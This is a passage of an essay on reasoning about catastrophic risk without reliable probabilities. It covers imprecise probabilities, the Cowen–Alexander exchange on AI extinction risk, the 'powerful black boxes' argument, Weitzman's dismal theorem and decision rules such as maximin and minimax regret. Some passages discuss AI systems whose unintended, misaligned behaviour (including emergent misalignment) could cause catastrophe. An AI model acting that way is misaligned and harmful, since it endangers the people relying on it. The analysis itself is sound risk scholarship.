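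Their case is strongest against treating 3% like the probability of a car accident. The tournament shows that well-informed people can look at the same evidence and give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more, which an average would hide. The tournament doesn't show that the lowest estimates are right.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single probability can also hide how little evidence is behind it. Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance of failure on the next trial both for a system with no failures in 8 trials and for one with 799 failures in 7,998 trials. Most people would feel that they know far more about the second system.

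An *imprecise probability* represents a belief by a set or range of probabilities. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a simple model of this kind in 1996. The forecaster imagines that she has already seen $s$ extra trials but does not know how many of them were failures. They might all have been successes or all have been failures. If she then sees $k$ failures in $n$ real trials, the probability that the next trial fails lies between

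$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

Before any trials, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the forecaster doesn't have to pretend she has a view. With $s$ set at 2, the range is 0 to 0.2 after 8 clean trials and 0 to 0.02 after 98. For the system with 799 failures, it is 0.0999 to 0.1001. Laplace's 10% is in the middle of the range both for that system and after 8 clean trials, but the range after 8 clean trials is much wider.

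Defenders of single numbers can answer that the difference shows in how much each estimate changes with new evidence. If the next trial is a failure, Laplace's rule raises the 10% to 18% for the system with 8 trials but leaves it almost unchanged for the other system. But someone who hears only "10%" can't tell how much it would change.

Walley's range depends heavily on $s$, which the forecaster has to choose. With $s = 1$, the range after 8 clean trials stops at 0.11 instead of 0.2. If she avoids the choice by allowing every value of $s$, the range never narrows, so she can't learn anything from the trials. With $s = 792$, for example, the upper limit after 8 clean trials is 792/800, or 0.99, and larger values bring it as close to 1 as anyone likes. Even after a million clean trials, a large enough $s$ would bring the limit just as close to 1.

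The answer is to limit $s$, and Walley suggested values of 1 or 2. This assumes that a few dozen trials would noticeably change any reasonable prior. The assumption is modest, but it is about the system, and ignorance alone does not support it. Like Laplace's rule, the model also requires the trials to be independent and alike.

More evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a machine reports the result. The machine either always reports correctly or always reports the opposite, and nobody knows which, so the probability that it reports correctly ranges from 0 to 1. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the machine reports heads, the coin landed heads only if the machine reports correctly, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. A report of tails has the same effect. The listener therefore knows in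 advance that either report will widen her probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the full range, and she might even pay not to hear it.

This seemingly absurd result arises because the report ties the coin, about which the listener knew a lot, to the machine, about which she knows nothing. Someone who gave each kind of machine a probability of 1/2 would stay at 1/2 for heads, but only because they assumed an even split that nothing supports. Still, if the listener had to bet on the coin, she could reasonably decide beforehand to ignore the report rather than act on the wider range.

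The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should always have sharp probabilities. He imagined two bets on the same statement, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A costs $10 if the statement is true and pays $15 if it is false. Bet B pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to turn both down. A person with a single probability $p$ will always accept at least one, because A has a positive expected value whenever $p$ is below 0.6, and B whenever $p$ is above 0.4.

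Suppose someone's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. On average, Bet A would gain her $12.50 if the probability were 0.1 and lose her $5 if it were 0.8, while Bet B would lose her $7.50 at 0.1 and gain her $10 at 0.8. It seems reasonable to decline each bet, but if she declines both, she gives up the $5 she would have been certain to gain by taking both.

Defenders of ranges answer that she should judge the two bets together, since taking both is better than refusing both whatever the probability is. Elga's supporters can ask why turning down bet A a minute ago should change how she treats bet B. A person who plans ahead can answer that she knew both bets were coming and settled on a plan that accepts at least one. So the example seems to count more against judging each bet in isolation than against having a range.

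A bet from the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates such a range. A critic of unquantified uncertainty imagined watching, from somewhere safe, a world that builds superintelligent AI. The bet pays a billion dollars if the AI does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, and the critic concluded from this that everybody has a probability in mind. But accepting the bet shows only that a person is not almost completely certain of disaster. The post's author replied that the bets he would take did imply some probabilities, but that he became less willing to bet as the odds approached even.

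## Whether ignorance is itself a reason for concern

People who agree that nobody can predict what a new technology will do often disagree about whether to worry. Some see no good reason to, while others think that not knowing is the best reason to worry. People have taken both positions on AI, and economists had a similar argument earlier about climate change.

### From ignorance to calm

The economist Tyler Cowen set out the calmer position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by American power and without truly radical changes in technology. He expected AI to end this period, and compared it with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's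 time foresaw these effects, and Cowen thinks nobody today can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI.

He called his response "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and that human extinction is a distant possibility like all the others. He thought people who think about AI often become frightened because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes it much easier to tell a story in which everything blows up than to describe how a whole society would adapt. He added that the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they get, and that they come to believe they can predict it.

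Cowen knew that critics would ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. He thought the long period of stability was ending anyway, so people should ask whether they would at least gain something from the upheaval. He expected AI to bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. He therefore wanted to "take the plunge", though he supported research on making AI safer and had funded some of it. Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that was far from certain.

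Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three reconstructions and tested them on an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship heading to Earth.

The first reconstruction relies on base rates. Hardly anything ever kills all of humanity, so we should start with a risk estimate near zero and raise it only for a strong argument. This doesn't work for starships, which have no base rate, or for AI, which fits several reference classes with different base rates. Alexander counted about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone. He also counted about a dozen cases of a more intelligent species evolving from an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* from *Homo habilis*,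 and claimed that the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which is a much neater pattern than the fossils support. The first class gives a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%, an extreme case of the reference class problem.

In the second reconstruction, extinction is one of a hundred possibilities, all treated as equally likely, so its probability is 1%. The aliens might instead be scientists or missionaries, or they might want to buy uranium. Listing another hundred harmless possibilities would halve the estimate without any new evidence about the aliens.

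The third treats anything unproven as having zero probability. Alexander compares it to the early coronavirus pandemic, when, by his account, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of spread between humans. Nobody had yet done a study that could have found any.

Alexander is right that all three arguments fail. The second also shows that extinction can be likely even if every scenario is unlikely. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of only 0.1%, but if people die out in 200 of them, the probability of extinction is 20%. Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant therefore doesn't tell us how likely extinction is, since it could fit a probability of 1% or Alexander's own estimate of 33%.

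But none of the reconstructions includes Cowen's answer about the plane, which compares the available choices without claiming that any of them is safe. In making that argument, however, Cowen predicts that AI will bring immense benefits and prolong American leadership, which is the kind of medium-term forecast he says nobody can make. And even if the old stability is ending, people may still have good reason to prefer a slower, safer transition.

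Cowen's best point is about disaster stories, and it is partly right. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America. The second must be at least as likely, because it includes the first. The detail made the story easier to picture and so easier to believe. Cowen also mocks the "nine-part argument" for doom, and the arithmetic supports him. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right.

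Someone who reached a 90% probability of disaster by dwelling on a single vivid story should therefore lower it. How much depends on how many other routes lead to the same disaster, because an unlikely step in one story lowers the probability of that story only. Stories about cures and abundance can be just as vivid. Cowen's explanation also partly weakens his own argument, because if destruction is easier than creation, disasters may be more common as well as easier to imagine.

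He could reply that societies adapt in ways nobody can describe beforehand. In 1900, about 40% of American workers worked on farms. Someone told then that the share would fall to about 2% could easily have predicted mass unemployment, but not the jobs that replaced farm work. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of economic ruin, but a weaker reply to predictions of extinction, because people have to survive in order to adapt.

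### From ignorance to alarm

Grace, Young and Hart (2024) make the opposite argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Their argument has four premises. First, people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Second, developers make AI systems by starting with random ones and changing them repeatedly until they behave as desired, so they don't understand the resulting mechanisms. Third, systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences than well-understood ones. Fourth, if such systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic. They conclude that very powerful technology which nobody understands would be an unprecedented source of existential risk.

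Grace and her co-authors question the first premise, since drug developers seem to rely heavily on trial and error. Brewers also made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did. Both the premise and the word "unprecedented" are therefore too strong. But other factors made such products fairly safe to use despite people's ignorance. A drug company tries a new drug on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Even so, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, harmed around 10,000 babies before its makers withdrew it in 1961. The drug could not spread beyond the people who took it or prevent its makers from withdrawing it.

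The second premise is largely true of current AI models, although researchers can already detect some particular problems inside them.

To assess the third premise, we need to separate the danger that ignorance causes from the danger it only accompanies. Suppose two hospitals own identical ventilators, but only one has the circuit diagrams. Both machines are equally likely to develop a fault, but the hospital with the diagrams is more likely to find it before it harms a patient. Ignorance increases the danger here by making faults harder to find and correct. Ignorance can also accompany danger because complicated systems are harder to understand and have more ways to go wrong. Understanding such a system fully would not remove all those ways.

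The evidence supports the view that poorly understood systems tend to be more dangerous than well-understood ones that are otherwise similar. Developers neither wanted nor expected emergent misalignment, and drugs with genetic support succeed more often, although much of the difference is in whether they work rather than whether they do harm. But in practice, systems are seldom alike in other respects. A well-understood new bridge could easily be more dangerous than a poorly understood drug that millions of people have taken for fifty years.

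The fourth premise is hard to deny because it is only that the consequences *may* be catastrophic. A power station is powerful, but most faults in its control system only shut it down. Anyone who argues that an unwanted consequence could become a catastrophe has to show how the harm could grow and why nobody would stop it.

Even if all four premises are true, the risk may still be small. As Grace and colleagues point out, the argument shows at most that the risk is unusually high. If an ordinary invention has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity, an invention 1,000 times as dangerous has a one in a million chance. With eight billion people alive, that still amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which would justify a good deal of safety work. But this estimate depends on the assumed risk of ordinary inventions and the size of the loss, and we can't infer either from our ignorance of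 the mechanism.

### What doubt does to an estimate

Suppose a forecaster has a detailed argument that puts the chance of some disaster at 1%. She then admits that the argument has an even chance of being worthless, in which case she would fall back on 20%. Her estimate becomes

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 10.5\%$$

A colleague who started at 90% and made the same admission would end at 55%. Greater doubt about their own reasoning should therefore make an optimist more concerned and a pessimist less concerned, so neither can treat uncertainty as support for the view they already hold.

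Both forecasters' estimates moved towards 20% because that was their fallback, and they need a reason for that figure too. If the first forecaster's fallback had been one in a million, doubting her argument would have lowered her estimate from 1% to about 0.5%. Much of the disagreement between Cowen and Alexander is about the fallback. Someone who sees AI as one more invention will fall back on a low number, unlike someone who compares it to an alien starship. The principle of indifference can't determine which fallback is right, just as it couldn't settle the cube factory problem.

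Ignorance can also widen a forecast without moving its average. Whether this matters depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose that floodwater $x$ metres deep does $x^2$ units of damage to a house, so that doubling the depth does four times the damage. This is a *convex loss*, one that grows faster than in proportion to its cause. The average damage is then

$$\text{average of } x^2 = \text{mean}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2$$

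where the standard deviation measures how far $x$ typically lies from its mean. In each row of the table, the owner expects 2 metres of water on average, and where there are two possible depths they are equally likely.

| Possible depths | Standard deviation | Average damage | Average damage if it can't exceed 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 m or 3 m | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 m or 4 m | 2 | 8 | 2 |

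In the third column, the average damage is twice as high when the owner is very unsure of the depth as when she is certain of it, even though the average depth is the same. In the last column, the whole house is worth 4 units, so 2 metres of water destroys it and deeper water can't do any more harm. Uncertainty then lowers the average damage, because the water may turn out to be shallower than 2 metres. If damage rose in proportion to depth, widening the forecast around the same average depth would not change the average damage.

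### Forecasting extremes from a few readings

A small sample makes forecasts of extreme events particularly uncertain. Suppose a town has measured its river's highest level in each of four years, and the readings have an average of 2 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre. The town's wall is 4 metres high, four standard deviations above the average. If yearly peaks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the town knew that this average and standard deviation were exactly right, the chance of water coming over the wall next year would be about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000.

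But the town has only estimated the mean and standard deviation. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the distance to the wall by $s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ readings. With four readings, the result is $4/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 3.58. They then look this up in Student's *t*-distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which resembles the bell curve but gives more probability to extreme values. The chance of a flood is now about 1.9%, or 1 in 54, nearly 600 times as high as before.

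Most of the increase comes from the possibility that the river varies more than these four years suggest. In a simplified example, the true standard deviation has a 90% chance of being half a metre and a 10% chance of being one and a half metres. Water would come over the wall with a probability of 0.003% in the first case and 9.1% in the second. The overall probability is therefore about 0.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the second case, which the town thinks unlikely.

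If the same average and standard deviation came from ten years of measurements, the chance would fall to about 0.2%, and with thirty years to about 0.02%. Even that would be several times the figure for a town that knew its river exactly. These figures all depend on the bell curve being right, which four readings can't confirm. The real danger could be greater, or it could be much smaller, for example if the river spills onto a wide plain upstream before it reaches 4 metres. Forecasters who know the mechanism can rule out extremes that they couldn't rule out from a short record.

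### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman applied the same reasoning to the future of civilisation in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He drew on 22 studies of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. On average, they gave a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. After roughly allowing for the gases that warming could release from thawing soils and the seabed, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". In 2021 the United Nations' climate panel judged that the warming from a doubling was very likely to be between 2 and 5 °C, not counting most of the slower releases that worried him. His theorem does not depend on the particular numbers.

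The argument starts from the idea that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Let $c$ be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth $c^{-\eta}$ times as much as it is today, where $\eta$ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With $\eta = 2$, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to 1% of today's level.

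Now let $y = \ln c$, so that $y$ is zero if consumption stays the same and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The value of an extra unit becomes $e^{-\eta y}$. Weitzman asked how much people should be willing to give up today to secure one extra unit for the future. The answer is the average of $e^{-\eta y}$, multiplied by a factor $\beta$ for the delay. If $y$ follows a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$, this comes to

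$$\beta \, e^{-\eta\mu + \frac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2}$$

which is an ordinary finite number.

Next he supposed that nobody knows $s$ and that people have to infer it from $n$ observations. As with the river, the forecast then has fatter tails. Far below the average, the probability density falls roughly as $1/|y|^{\,n+k}$, where $k$ represents the strength of people's prior knowledge. Meanwhile the value of an extra unit rises as $e^{\eta|y|}$. To find how much each level of disaster contributes to the average, multiply the two:

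$$\frac{e^{\eta |y|}}{|y|^{\,n+k}}$$

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the contributions grow without limit as the disasters get worse, and the average is infinite. More observations raise $n$, which postpones the growth, but no finite number of them prevents it.

Weitzman believed that people would pay only a finite amount, so he set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to $\lambda$, the amount society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If $\lambda$ is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, about what economists estimate for a single human life, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption. If $\lambda$ is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the minimum is 0.1%. Under the *dismal theorem*, the amount people should give up grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises, whatever the values of $n$ and $k$. He described the theorem as a generalised precautionary principle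 for potentially unlimited losses.

He argued that replacing infinity with a finite number makes the answer depend on a choice nobody knows how to make. In one of his examples, people face a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With $\eta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, they should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove that risk. With the same probability of catastrophe, the formula gives 33% if $\lambda$ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000.

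The infinity comes from disasters in which $|y|$ exceeds $(n+k)/\eta$, the point beyond which the contributions start to grow. If $n + k$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 2, consumption must fall below about 0.7% of today's level, which is a terrible but imaginable collapse. If $n + k$ is 100, the entire world's consumption must be worth less than a cent a year. With that much evidence, any sensible minimum removes the problem. Weitzman accepted that, for a fixed minimum, the answer stabilizes as evidence accumulates. The theorem is therefore most worrying when people have very little evidence about extremes and can't say how bad things could get.

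### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus of Yale had pioneered the economic models that Weitzman was criticising. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. He developed his objections in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

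Planners deciding how far from a geological fault people may build might choose 100 metres if they prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years. They could then consider the worst in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years, and so on. Usually the distance soon stops changing much. Sometimes it changes a good deal before settling, which Nordhaus called weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling, so there is no best distance. The dismal theorem describes this last situation, and Nordhaus wanted to know how often it occurs in practice.

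Fat tails alone do not produce it. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, so a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. (This $k$ is not Weitzman's, and Nordhaus writes $\alpha$ for what Weitzman calls $\eta$.) The expected loss of welfare is finite if and only if

$$k + 2 - \alpha > 0$$

It is finite with $k = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2.5$ and infinite with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 3.5$, though both distributions have fat tails. So the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, and the result also depends on whether the fat tail belongs to consumption itself or, as Weitzman assumed, to its logarithm.

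Nordhaus also found it absurd to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, we would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies don't behave this way. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* recounts two of his examples: physicists run particle colliders despite a tiny reported chance of destroying the Earth, and the American government was then spending only about $4 million a year tracking asteroids. Such behaviour shows that people don't treat extinction as infinitely bad, though it could also show that they neglect small risks.

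Another objection is that the theorem does not account for the effects of policies. It concerns how bad the future might be, but a decision depends on how much an action would change that. If nobody could deflect the very largest asteroids, those asteroids would not affect which asteroid policy is best, however much they added to the expected loss.

Nordhaus also examined two historical data sets on collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but less so about the end of civilisation, because a collapse that left no one to keep records could not appear in the data. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, but that people should keep watching for one.

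Nordhaus also expected people to notice and correct course if the climate began to change dangerously fast. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that the atmosphere recovers too slowly to rely on this. By his rough figures, 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add is still there after 10 years, 35% after 100 and 20% after 1,000. He agreed that it could make sense to wait and see with a pollutant that disappears within weeks.

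Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes Nordhaus's warning that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because so many technologies could conceivably end in disaster. Weitzman answered that he knew of only about half a dozen serious candidates, including runaway computer systems, and that each deserved its own rough assessment. For genetically modified crops, he used knowledge of the mechanism to put a limit on the danger. He thought they were much less worrying than the climate, because evolution had already tried endless combinations of genes and few of the results could outcompete wild plants.

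Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, and Weitzman had largely conceded it by setting a minimum. The theorem is still useful as a warning about sensitivity. If leaving out the worst 1% of outcomes changes which policy is best, an analyst's precise-looking answer is not worth much. Weitzman wrote that the theorem supported stronger climate policy but did not establish how much stronger.

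He also argued that people should not settle on a middle position when experts disagree. If one expert says your house doesn't need fire insurance and an equally credible one says it does, you wouldn't choose between them at random, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than buying insurance you didn't need. This reasoning is sensible for a house, where the premium is modest and everyone knows that houses burn. It is less convincing if the premium is most of what you own, or if dozens of experts each warn of a different disaster.

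### When the reasoning reverses

Wide uncertainty attracts people who can gain much more than they can lose. An investor who puts $1,000 into a new company can lose at most $1,000 but could make a hundred times that, so she may prefer an unpredictable idea to a predictable one with the same average result. A company testing a drug whose mechanism is unknown is in a similar position, as long as the trial is small and doctors watch the patients closely. If benefits grow as $x^2$, the flood table applies to them too, and a less certain forecast has a higher average benefit.

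Whether humanity is in the investor's position with AI depends partly on values, and Weitzman's formula with $\eta = 2$ already assumes an answer. Under this formula, halving everyone's consumption does as much harm as raising it without limit would do good, so no gain could make up for a 50% chance of losing more than half. Someone who thinks that a long and flourishing future would be worth far more than the present, and that AI makes such a future more likely, would reject the formula. But they should also think extinction is much worse than Weitzman's minimum allows, because it would destroy that future as well as the present.

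Doing nothing can also have unknown outcomes. Refusing an unexplained drug leaves the patient with the disease, and slowing AI might delay a defence against some future pandemic. Cowen's reply about the plane is strongest here. If both choices have fat tails of the kind Weitzman described, his method gives an infinite expected loss for each and can't recommend either. Weitzman saw this difficulty, and asked how to compare the worst cases of warming with those of nuclear power or of deliberately cooling the planet. Someone who counts the unknown dangers of only one choice, whether acting or waiting, has chosen the answer in advance.

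Ignorance of how a system works becomes a reason for concern when four other conditions hold. The system must have a plausible way to do very great harm, with nothing to keep that harm tolerable. The possible harm must grow faster than the possible benefit as the range of forecast outcomes widens. People must be unlikely to notice the trouble in time to undo it, and they must have an alternative whose own unknowns are less dangerous. An AI model that can only suggest film titles to its users probably doesn't meet the first condition, but the same model in control of a power grid might, even though its developers understand it equally well in both cases. Whether people have a duty to act when all four conditions hold is a separate question, though they would then have grounds for one beyond ignorance alone.

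## Decision rules for choices without reliable probabilities

Suppose a regulator has good reason to worry about a system that nobody can explain, and must decide what to do with it. The system is either sound or faulty. She can release it fully, release it only to a few closely watched users, or withhold it. The table assigns an invented value to each outcome, where 0 means no change from the present.

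| Choice | System is sound | System is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 |
| Limited release | 80 | −60 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

She would release the system fully if she knew it was sound and withhold it if she knew it was faulty. Limited release is therefore never the best choice in hindsight, but it may still be the best choice while she doesn't know whether the system is sound.

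### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a number on the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Later writers often used "uncertainty" for both. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this usage unfortunate and prefers "ignorance" for choices without probabilities.

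Luce and Raiffa (1957) illustrate the difference between risk and ignorance in *Games and Decisions* with a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a rotten sixth would spoil them all. If the cook is a farmer who knows that the sixth egg is rotten in 0.8% of such cases, he faces a risk. Suppose instead that the cook is a city boy whose first five eggs were white and whose sixth is speckled brown and unusually large. He knows what might happen but has no idea how likely it is, so he faces a *decision under ignorance*.

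Many real choices fall between known probabilities and complete ignorance. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you bet on the colour of the ball drawn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when betting on two colours, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

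No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing red over black suggests that people think red is more likely. In the second choice, yellow wins either way, so they should prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if they think black is more likely than red. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. The rejected bets involve *ambiguity*, where people know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one number. Ellsberg insisted that such choices could be deliberate and orderly.

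### Careful choices and gloomy forecasts

A person can choose cautiously without believing the worst. A doctor who sees a child with a fever and a stiff neck may start antibiotics before the lab results arrive, even though she thinks the cause is probably a virus. Similarly, if the regulator gives the system a 10% chance of being faulty, she thinks it is probably sound, but she can still choose limited release because its average value is 66, compared with −10 for full release.

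Putting the caution into the forecast instead causes problems. Suppose a tester thinks the chance of a fault is 1% but reports 10% to be safe. At 1%, full release has the higher average, 89 against 78.6. The regulator might still prefer limited release, accepting a slightly lower average to avoid a disaster, but the tester has made that decision for her without telling her. If she then adds her own margin, they have counted the same caution twice.

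A forecaster can also sound cautious by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Such a forecaster is cautious about making bold claims, but a regulator who relied on the prediction could take a very large risk.

### Maximin

The simplest cautious rule is *maximin*, which means picking the choice whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −1,000, −60 and 0, so the regulator withholds the system. She doesn't need any probabilities, and if the table is right, the result can't be worse than 0.

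Maximin comes from game theory, where it protects a player against an opponent who wants her to lose. Luce and Raiffa point out that nature is not such an opponent, because what nature does doesn't depend on her choice. The comparison to an opponent fits better when attackers will search a released system for weaknesses. Luce and Raiffa thought such an extremely conservative rule might sometimes be wise even without an opponent.

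The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst result is. Harsanyi (1975) made this objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, where he criticised the philosopher John Rawls for using the rule in his theory of justice. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires him to fly there the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin he must take the dull job, however safe the flight and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi added, anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

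This example works partly because we know that flying is very safe. The traveller faces a risk in Knight's sense, so by following maximin he would be ignoring good information, which the city boy with the speckled egg doesn't have. But Harsanyi's objection also applies to the regulator. Under maximin, she would withhold the system even if full release were worth a billion when the system was sound and limited release could lose only 1 when it was faulty. She may not know the chance of a fault, but withholding would make sense in that case only if she were almost certain of one.

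Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought this happened only when it gave much the same results as weighing outcomes by their probabilities.

Under maximin, a payment that is the same for all three choices can also change the regulator's decision, although it should not affect which choice is best. Suppose an insurer will pay her office 200 if the system turns out to be faulty, whatever she decides. The second column becomes −800, 140 and 200. The worst results are now −800 for full release, 80 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so she switches from withholding to limited release.

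### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that people should look at what they might lose by choosing wrongly. The *regret* of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result any available choice would have given in the same circumstances. Under *minimax regret*, a person picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret.

| Choice | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
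| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

She therefore chooses limited release. The insurance payment no longer matters, because adding the same amount to every entry in a column leaves the differences between them unchanged. Unlike maximin, this rule also takes account of the benefits she would give up by withholding a sound system.

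However, the option with the smallest maximum regret can change when someone adds an option that the regulator would never take. Suppose a colleague proposes withholding the system and also banning the developer's older products. The wider ban would gain 50 if the system is faulty, because the older products would share the fault, and lose 500 if it is sound. The best result in the faulty column is now 50 instead of 0, so the largest regrets are 1,050 for full release, 110 for limited release, 100 for withholding and 600 for the wider ban. The regulator rejects the ban but switches from limited release to withholding.

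A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind if it carries information. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then mentions that the chef also has snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both, but he switches to steak because he thinks only good restaurants serve them. The colleague's proposal tells the regulator nothing about the system, so it gives her no such reason to change her choice. Someone who wanted her to withhold the system could get that result just by adding options to the list.

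Luce and Raiffa show that comparing only two options at a time, an obvious repair, can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose that in three possible states, option A yields 10, 5 and 1, option B yields 0, 10 and 4, and option C yields 5, 2 and 10. When A is compared with B, A's largest regret is 5 and B's is 10, so A is preferred. In the same way, B is preferred to C, with largest regrets of 6 and 8, and C is preferred to A, with largest regrets of 5 and 9.

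Minimax regret can also favour leaving the decision to chance. If the regulator chose at random, with a 5/7 probability of limited release and a 2/7 probability of withholding, her average regret would be about 43, less than 60, whether the system was sound or faulty. Few regulators would want to explain that procedure to the public. Luce and Raiffa also quote a more basic doubt from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who said nobody had clearly shown that a difference in value measures regret. For example, a fall from 11 to 9 may not feel, or matter, the same as a fall from 5 to 3.

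### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in a series of notes in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The regulator gives a weight $h$ between 0 and 1 to the best result of each choice and the remaining weight to its worst result:

$$\text{score} = h \times \text{best} + (1-h) \times \text{worst}$$

With $h = 0$ this is maximin, and with $h = 1$ she considers only the best possible outcome. Full release scores $1{,}100h - 1{,}000$, limited release scores $140h - 60$, and withholding always scores 0. Limited release therefore scores highest when $h$ is between about 0.43 and 0.98.

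Luce and Raiffa suggest finding her $h$ from a simpler choice. Suppose she can have either a certain payment or a gamble that pays 1 in one state and 0 in another, and she knows nothing about which state is true. If the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of the gamble is 3/8, her $h$ is 3/8, and she should withhold the system. This measures how hopeful she is, but it doesn't show that her hopefulness is justified or that she should be equally hopeful about two different systems.

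The rule also considers only the best and worst results. Suppose one choice gives 0 in one of 100 possible states and 1 in the other 99, while another gives 1 in that one state and 0 in the rest. Both have a best result of 1 and a worst of 0, so the rule scores them equally whatever $h$ is, even though most people would much prefer the first choice.

Hurwicz answered that this preference treats the number of states as a sign of how likely they are. A completely ignorant person could just as well have lumped the 99 states together as one, and then the two choices would look alike. The cube factory showed the same problem with counting possibilities. But a regulator who has some reason for listing the states separately will want a rule that takes the middle results into account. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a rule in which the regulator ranks each choice's results from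 worst to best and gives each rank its own weight. If all the weights are equal, this is a simple average.

### Expected value

Most decision theorists by Harsanyi's time thought people should assign probabilities and choose the highest average result. (Strictly, they average *utilities*, numbers that already reflect how much each result matters to the person, and the values in the release table are meant in this way.) If the chance of a fault is $p$, the averages are

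$$\text{full: } 100 - 1{,}100p \qquad \text{limited: } 80 - 140p \qquad \text{withholding: } 0$$

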